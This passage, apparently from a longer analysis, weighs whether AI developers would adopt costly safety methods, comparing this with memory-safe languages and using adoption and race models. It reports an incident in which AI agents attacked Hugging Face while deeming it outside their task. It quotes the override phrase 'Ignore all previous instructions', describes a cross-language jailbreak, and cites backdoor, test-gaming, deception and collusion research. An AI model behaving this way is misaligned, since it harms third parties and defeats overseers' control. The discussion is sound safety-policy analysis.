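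Anthropic, meanwhile, had withdrawn a promise that might have cost it much more. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them, but in February 2026 it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

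### Why developers paid some costs and refused others

The most obvious difference is how long work could stop. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company could end them once it had repaired particular systems. Anthropic's old pledge could have stopped its most important work for as long as the safety problem remained unsolved.

OpenAI also had to deal with failures that had already happened. An agent that escapes from a company's systems can damage the company by exposing its secrets or frightening its customers. OpenAI bore a larger share of the damage ($a$ in the previous section's adoption condition) than a router maker does when a customer's network is attacked. The evidence about Astra's hacking ability was partly different because it concerned harm the model might cause later. A recent incident therefore probably made OpenAI more willing to pause, but it was not the only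 reason.

Anthropic abandoned its pledge because it didn't want to stop while competitors continued. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. A competitor's refusal to slow down evidently doesn't prevent a short pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to release models quickly and to avoid an embarrassing accident.

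These cases are too few to show which of these influences mattered most. They come from two companies within one year, and the pauses were short and close to an incident. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have paused for two weeks without the break-in, or for six months after it. Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company did during a pause. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

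Customer demand best explains why developers adopted training on human ratings. Language models trained only to continue text behaved erratically and often ignored instructions. Researchers had people rate the models' answers, then trained the models to produce answers that people would rate highly. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). Dung and Mai add that the training makes models less likely to insult customers, which companies want to avoid whether or not they worry about catastrophes.

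However, Lin and colleagues later showed that this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Of the remedies they tried, merging models reduced these losses the most. Companies accepted the losses because the training helped customers more than it hurt them.

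The benefit for safety is less certain. People can't reliably rate answers that go far beyond their own knowledge, so the method may fail on systems much more capable than the people rating them. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. As with Java, customers wanted the technology for reasons that had little to do with safety, so its popularity is weak evidence that developers would pay for safety alone.

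### What the tax buys

David Krueger, an AI researcher, dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have a safe system. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), he made a similar objection to the claim that some methods have a negative tax because they improve the product. Such claims overlook the cost of finding out whether the system is safe. For example, training on human ratings can make a chatbot more useful but still leave its developer unsure how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

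Krueger expects that keeping people involved in decisions will become very expensive. An organisation may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system that directs its own development could make the same decision in milliseconds. The 1% overhead of Anthropic's classifiers doesn't include this kind of delay. OpenAI's pauses are more similar to it, since people used them to examine and repair the systems before training continued.

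He also thinks partly aligned systems can be especially dangerous. Developers have little reason to release a system that hardly works, but they can earn a lot of money from one that is useful and still untrustworthy. In his example, a developer can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all among people who would get none of the money.

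Dung and Mai's comparison of seven methods helps to show what developers get for a low tax. Many companies plan to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one will work if another fails. If ten safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

If all ten fail in the same circumstances, the chance that they all fail is still 0.1, and the other nine add no protection. Dung and Mai therefore asked which methods would fail under the same conditions. Besides a prohibitive tax, they considered six conditions, including a model that pretends to be aligned during training, AI systems that collude, and sudden jumps in ability. The table shows how many conditions threaten each method, according to their summary.

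| Method | Likely tax | Conditions that threaten it, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Low | 5 |
| Training on an AI system's ratings | Low | 6 |
| Having a weaker system train a stronger one | Low | 6 |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Having AI systems debate before a human judge | Unclear, perhaps moderate | 5 |
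| A system that explains the world without pursuing goals | High | None clearly, 2 uncertain |
| Building up abilities through tasks that people divide into parts | High | 1 |

The three cheapest methods are threatened by almost the same conditions, so a company that uses all three may be much less safe than the number of methods suggests. The two expensive methods look better, but that is a judgement about proposals nobody has tried on a leading system. Dung and Mai also write in their summary that deception and collusion do not threaten the last method, but in their main text they write that both might.

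Developers may not need the methods with the highest tax. Dung and Mai point out that debate and adjustments to a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses. Together they might cover every condition except one, in which a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine it with their usual training. For the two expensive methods, Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects, which would face less commercial pressure than private laboratories.

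So far, AI developers have mostly been offered safety methods that require little sacrifice but give only partial protection, or that require a large sacrifice and are unproven. A company that declines to build a system without goals may be unwilling to make that sacrifice, but it may also doubt that the system would be useful or safe. Nobody has yet offered developers a method that demonstrably makes a powerful system safe but reduces its ability by, say, a fifth, so their choices up to 2026 can't show whether they would accept one.

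## Does the history predict how a costly AI safety method would spread?

Any forecast of whether AI developers would accept an effective but costly safety method must rely on indirect evidence, such as the history of memory safety. At least two earlier works compare AI safety with software security. They explain why failures happen and how engineers might prevent them, but don't estimate how quickly developers would adopt a remedy.

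### Patching C and fine-tuning models

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) likens safety fine-tuning, the usual way of making language models safe, to decades of patching C. In this method, a developer further trains a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, using examples of requests it should refuse. Users can send far more kinds of request than the examples cover. GPT-4o, for instance, refused to explain which tools a person needs to break into a car when asked in English or Japanese. When the Japanese request asked for a reply in English, the model listed tools for damaging a car. The researchers suspect that its training included examples in each language but none that mixed the two.

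In language models, the closest parallel to a memory bug is prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions. Both reach the model as a single piece of text, so the model can't reliably distinguish them. A buffer overflow is similar in that the processor may run an attacker's input as instructions. For 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models.

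Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers use more principled designs, such as systems with mathematical guarantees. One of the four researchers, Yoshua Bengio, has proposed such a design. The history of memory safety partly supports their prediction. Testing and patching alone did not reduce the number of memory bugs in Android, but partial protections made some attacks much harder. They don't discuss the problem that systems programmers declined for decades to use the principled remedies available for memory bugs.

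*Security Mindset* (2022) is an essay by elspood, an engineer who has spent more than twenty years attacking and defending computer systems. Elspood tested one organisation's website every year and always found the same flaw, which let attackers insert code into a page. The organisation would block the text used in the latest test, and elspood would find another that worked. Elspood eventually found lasting remedies for about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications, usually by making it impossible for programmers to introduce the bug. For example, buffer overflows disappeared from web applications because programmers lost direct access to memory. Elspood doubts that most AI researchers would accept comparable limits on their work.

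Elspood also found that support from an organisation's leaders predicted its rate of security defects better than anything else. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a report of a security flaw without fixing the flaw. Outside pressure was much weaker. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. These are one engineer's impressions, without published data, but they agree with the economists' view that firms neglect security when other people bear the damage.

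### The argument from history

Makers of systems software declined memory safety while it had a large running cost and outsiders bore most of the damage from insecure code. Some adopted it within a few years of Rust's release, once the running cost had fallen and they could benefit from it themselves. AI developers also pay for safety themselves, while other people would bear most of the damage from an accident. A rough forecast based on the software case is therefore that developers will decline a safety method with a large running cost, even if it works, and adopt one that is cheap or useful to them.

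The conclusion follows only if AI developers are in much the same position as software makers. Their positions differ in at least six ways, some of which suggest faster adoption and others slower.

### No compiler can check alignment

A firm that adopts Rust can verify what it is getting, because the compiler rejects ordinary code that breaks Rust's memory-safety rules and anyone with the source code can repeat the check. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can certify an AI system's alignment in this way. People disagree about values and change their minds, so there is no fixed specification to check. Computer scientists have also proved that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently complex program, whether it meets a given specification. Tests can mislead too. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues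 trained models on texts describing safety evaluations. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with the tests can make a model look safer than it is.

The proofs are less discouraging than they sound, because memory safety has a similar limit. No procedure can decide for every C program whether it will misuse memory. Rust's designers avoided the problem by having the compiler reject any ordinary code it can't verify, including some that would have run correctly. AI researchers might similarly restrict themselves to systems they can check, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. But a use-after-free is much easier to define than what people intend, and a system simple enough to verify might be much less useful.

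The lack of a test makes adoption slower than in software. Suppose a developer thinks a safety method has a probability $w$ of working. The adoption condition, which compares the costs of switching with the developer's benefits, then becomes

$$R + S < w\,aD + B$$

where $R$ is the running cost, $S$ the switching cost, $D$ the damage that a working method would prevent, $a$ the developer's share of that damage and $B$ any other benefit. A developer who thinks the method has a 30% chance of working will count only 30% of the damage it might avoid. Customers can't verify the method either, so they are unlikely to pay extra for it.

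### Years instead of decades

Software makers could wait for a better remedy for memory bugs. Heartbleed and many other bugs did harm in the meantime, but engineers repaired the damage and learned from it. AI developers may have only years, though nobody knows how many, before their systems could do far greater harm.

AI safety methods might spread faster than memory-safe languages did, because lack of time is a reason to adopt a method as soon as it is ready. AI research can also reduce computing overhead quickly, as when Anthropic removed most of the overhead of its classifiers in a year. But the classifiers were added to an existing model, whereas Rust was a new language that took about a decade to develop. Elspood recalls that the software industry also spent a long time trying many wrong remedies for code inserted into web pages before it found the right one.

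The shortage of time will therefore probably speed up adoption once a good method exists, but it gives researchers less time to develop one. A delay that was only expensive for software could make an AI safety method arrive too late.

### Models are easier to replace than old code

AI companies replace their models much sooner than programmers replace old C code, some of which still runs in kernels and routers decades after it was written. According to a table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. If each release was an opportunity to introduce a new safety method, OpenAI had five in less than nine months.

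But developers can't always withdraw an old model. Epoch AI's table includes several models that anyone can download and keep running, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies. Developers also reuse much from earlier models when they build a new one, including tools, data and training procedures they have refined for years. So the main obstacle to changing the method may be the way developers build models, even if each model is short-lived.

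Developers replace AI models quickly, which should make adoption much faster for a method that fits the existing training procedure but helps less if the method requires a different one. If Leike is right that current techniques won't last, developers may also have to repeat the safety work for every new model.

### A handful of developers

Memory safety required millions of programmers to learn new habits. The recent models in Epoch AI's table come from nine developers, five in the United States and four in China. If their leaders agreed on a safety method, they could introduce it without retraining a whole profession, as Apple did when it added memory tagging to the iPhone. The small number of AI developers should make adoption faster, especially if elspood is right about the importance of leaders.

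The small number helps less if safety requires every developer to adopt the method. Rust protects a firm's own software whatever its competitors do, but a developer that builds its own AI safely may still suffer from a disaster caused by someone else's. Suppose each of the nine developers has a 90% chance of adopting a method, and they decide independently. The chance that all nine adopt it is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

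In practice, AI companies watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. The number of developers able to build dangerous systems will also probably grow as the technology spreads. The first few companies could therefore adopt a method faster than software makers adopted Rust, but universal adoption could still be difficult.

### Damage that can't be repaired

Engineers can recover from most software failures by restoring the data and fixing the bug, but an AI disaster might leave nobody able to repair it. That possibility could make developers more careful, because their own lives and companies would be at risk.

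Engineers have sometimes paid for extreme reliability when failure would cause heavy losses. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines, or $75 a line each year. NASA aimed for 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or 4 in the whole program. A typical professional codebase has 15 to 50 per thousand lines, which would mean at least 6,000 in a program that size. But NASA would have borne much of the loss from a failed mission, and it had no competitor offering the same customers a cheaper spacecraft.

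A private developer can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so $a$ in the adoption condition is 1%. The people who run the company may also fear for their lives, but they would bear a tiny share of the total harm. A larger possible disaster therefore doesn't give the company a proportionately larger reason to prevent it.

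Developers would also have less opportunity to learn from a disaster that can't be repaired. Elspood warns that alignment researchers probably won't get the series of real examples of each kind of failure that security engineers had. They have had some examples so far, including one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it". OpenAI could study the incident and pause its training. If more small failures precede a large one, adoption could be faster than it was for memory-safe languages. If the first serious failure is irreversible, developers will have to act on a danger they have never seen, and the history of memory safety suggests they would do so slowly.

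### Would rivals refuse even a small cost?

Competition also slowed the adoption of memory-safe languages, since reviewers compared browsers on speed. It may matter more in AI if developers think the first company to build a very powerful system will gain a lasting advantage.

Jensen and colleagues treat AI development as a contest. The formula at the start of this history describes how much safety a developer gets for its spending. A second formula describes who wins. If two developers have performance $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first wins with probability

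$$q_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

The winner receives a prize worth 1 if no disaster happens. If one does happen, nobody receives the prize and each developer loses an amount $d$. In the main version of the model, either developer can cause the disaster, whoever wins. If $\sigma$ is the probability of avoiding it, the first developer's expected gain, before it pays for computing power, is

$$u_1 = \sigma q_1 - (1-\sigma)d$$

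Suppose the two developers are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 90%. One of them considers a safety method that would raise this to 92% but reduce its performance by 10%. Its chance of winning would fall to 90/190, or 47.4%. If its loss from a disaster would equal the value of the prize ($d = 1$), its expected gain rises from 0.350 to 0.356, and it adopts the method. If the loss would be only half as large, its expected gain falls from 0.400 to 0.396, and it rejects the method. In both cases the method would increase the two developers' combined expected gain, because one of them would still win and a disaster would be less likely.

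In this version of the contest, a 10% loss of performance lowers the developer's chance of winning by less than three percentage points. The claim that rivals will refuse even a small loss of performance therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as that all customers choose the best model even if it is only slightly better. It is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth.

The model also shows what may happen as computing power becomes cheaper. If a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

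$$2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much safety and performance respond to spending, and $\theta$ is the safety tax. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $\theta$ is 2, odds of 99 to 1 fall to 70 to 1, although the developer has doubled its safety budget. It would have to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety just to remain as safe as before.

Helping a careful developer doesn't always reduce the danger. Jensen and colleagues found that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because the developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, because a rival that falls slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues solved their model by computer for selected values, and its developers make all their decisions at once, whereas real companies can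 respond to one another over several years.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about a race that is already under way. To see why in a simplified example, suppose the first company to release a powerful system gains 10, the second gains 1, and the expected damage from a disaster is 50 for each, whichever releases first. If its rival is certain to release, a company that waits expects 1 − 50 = −49, while one that releases first expects 10 − 50 = −40. The company is therefore better off releasing first, even though both would have been better off if neither had released. Raising the damage to 500 would not change the company's choice, because it would lower both payoffs by the same amount.

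The result depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. If each company will wait as long as the other does, waiting is worth 0 and releasing is worth −40, so a larger possible disaster does discourage them. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which companies decide whether to cooperate before the race begins and can sustain cooperation if the possible damage exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models disagree mainly because they start at different points in the race. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and having the winner share the prize. If the second company in the example also received 10, neither would gain by rushing.

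Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI's August 2026 pause counts somewhat against this, because it followed the attack on Hugging Face and came after Anthropic had said it would continue. But the pause lasted only two weeks and OpenAI was not giving up a decisive lead, so it is a weak test of a model in which the winner takes nearly everything.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that many incentives favour safety. A household robot that might kill the cat would not sell, so its maker has to solve that problem first. Accidents can also be expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Executives don't want to endanger themselves or their families. Drug companies, like AI companies, race to be first, but regulation, liability and customers' demands generally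 stop them from abandoning safety.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that these incentives will be enough. They work best against systems that visibly misbehave during testing, which nobody would want to use. He is more worried about a system that is useful and passes its tests but would seek power in circumstances the tests didn't cover. A capable system might even behave well during testing in order to be released. The maker might then believe it had already done enough to make the system safe, and competition would give it little reason to look further.

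Competition between AI developers probably makes them adopt safety methods more slowly than software companies adopted memory-safe languages, but mostly when the methods prevent failures customers can't see. When failures would annoy customers or embarrass the company, competition can favour the safer product.

### How much is a two-point loss worth?

The cost of a safety method is easier to judge if one converts it into time. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 when it came out in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 a year later. If a safety method costs a developer 2 points, the developer falls behind by

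$$\frac{2}{15} \times 52 \approx 7$$

weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A 2-point loss could therefore cost a typical leader its whole time in first place.

The effect would vary a lot between models. The table shows what would have happened to three models that led the publicly available models when they came out, if each had scored 2 points lower and every other model's score had stayed the same.

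| Model | Released | Actual score | With 2 points less | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.7 | Never leads, because Gemini 3 Pro already has 153.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 155.9 | Never leads, because OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, released the same day, has 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 159.3 | Loses the lead after seven weeks to Claude Fable 5, with 161.0 |

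Losing the lead may matter less than the table suggests. Epoch AI gives a likely range of 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a 2-point difference is well within the uncertainty of the score. Many customers choose a model for its price or its performance on one job. The lead has also changed so often that the main developers must have survived losing it. A developer that refuses a safety method because it would lower its score by 2 points may be more worried about publicity or investors than about customers.

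The 2 points are an assumption, since researchers usually measure how much a safety method lowers performance on particular tests, and those results don't convert directly into index points. A delay can also be converted into points. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all progress, they would have set the company back about 1 point. This rough comparison suggests that OpenAI had already accepted a delay of the same order as the one in the example.

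It matters whether the loss occurs once or keeps growing. A developer that loses 2 points and then improves as fast as its rivals stays seven weeks behind. If a method instead slows its progress by 10%, the developer falls 1.5 points further behind each year. After two years it is 3 points behind, or about ten weeks, and the gap keeps growing as long as it uses the method and its rivals don't.

If every leading developer accepted the same 2-point loss, none would fall behind the others, and customers would get each level of ability about seven weeks later. That seems a modest delay for the whole industry to accept in exchange for a method that substantially reduced the risk of a disaster, but a single developer would still be reluctant to accept the loss alone.

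### Adding to the training or building a new kind of system

Some safety methods fit into the way developers already build models. A developer usually trains a model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on ratings of its answers. Dung and Mai note that several alignment methods are fairly easy to combine with this procedure, because the model gets most of its abilities in the first stage and the later stages mainly bring them out. Tice and colleagues added invented documents to the training text, which also fits the procedure. Such methods resemble the partial protections for C, which programmers could often switch on by recompiling their code.

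Other methods would require a new kind of system, so adopting them would be more like rewriting a program than recompiling it. One is Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues' design for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. Its developer would train the main parts from scratch to weigh possible theories and estimate how uncertain each answer is. In another method, iterated amplification, a person divides each difficult task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the developer uses the combined result to train a stronger system. According to Dung and Mai, nobody seems to have trained a leading system this way, because having people divide up every task would be very expensive.

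The table applies the adoption condition to one imaginary method of each type. The figures are assumed, in millions of dollars over the life of one model. They are chosen so that the new system prevents ten times as much damage and, in both cases, the developer bears 10% of the damage.

| | Added to existing training | New kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost, including lost sales | −100 | −5,000 |
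| Switching cost | −20 | −3,000 |
| Avoided damage that the developer would bear | +150 | +1,500 |
| Other benefits | +50 | 0 |
| Total for the developer | +80 | −6,500 |
| Total for society | +1,430 | +7,000 |

The developer adopts the cheap method but declines the expensive new system, even though the new system would be better for society. It would adopt the cheap method even if it bore only 5% of the damage, but it would have to bear more than 53% to adopt the new system. If the new system had only a 50% chance of working, its expected benefit to society would fall to $7.5 billion, less than the $8 billion it costs. Declining it would then make sense for society too, so evidence that a method works could matter as much as a lower price.

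On these assumptions, methods that fit into existing training would spread quickly, perhaps within months, because a developer could include them in its next model without replacing decades of old code. But a method that is easy to adopt may give only partial protection. A software maker that used stack canaries could truthfully say it followed best practice, and an AI developer could likewise list several easily adopted methods that Dung and Mai expect to all fail under much the same conditions.

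A new kind of AI system would probably spread slowly or not at all while it remained expensive to run. Mozilla paid for Rust's development, and a new kind of AI system might need a similar sponsor, such as the publicly funded projects that Dung and Mai suggest. They also recommend keeping alternative methods in reserve in case the current ones stop working. For example, developers could prepare a form of training meant to produce systems that don't resist being shut down, and switch to it if resistance became a serious problem. Switching would be easier if researchers had already tested the method.

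Developers might also be able to introduce a new kind of system gradually, as Android's programmers did with Rust. One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check an ordinary AI system's actions before the system carries them out. The developer would keep its most capable model, but the checks would add computation and delay. Suppose the checker uses 40% as much computation as the main model for each action it examines. Checking every action would add 40% to the total computation, while checking only the riskiest 5% would add 2%. To check only the riskiest actions, the developer would need a reliable way to identify them. It is also unclear whether the checker could understand a much more capable system well enough to catch its mistakes, so developers would have to test that before relying on it.
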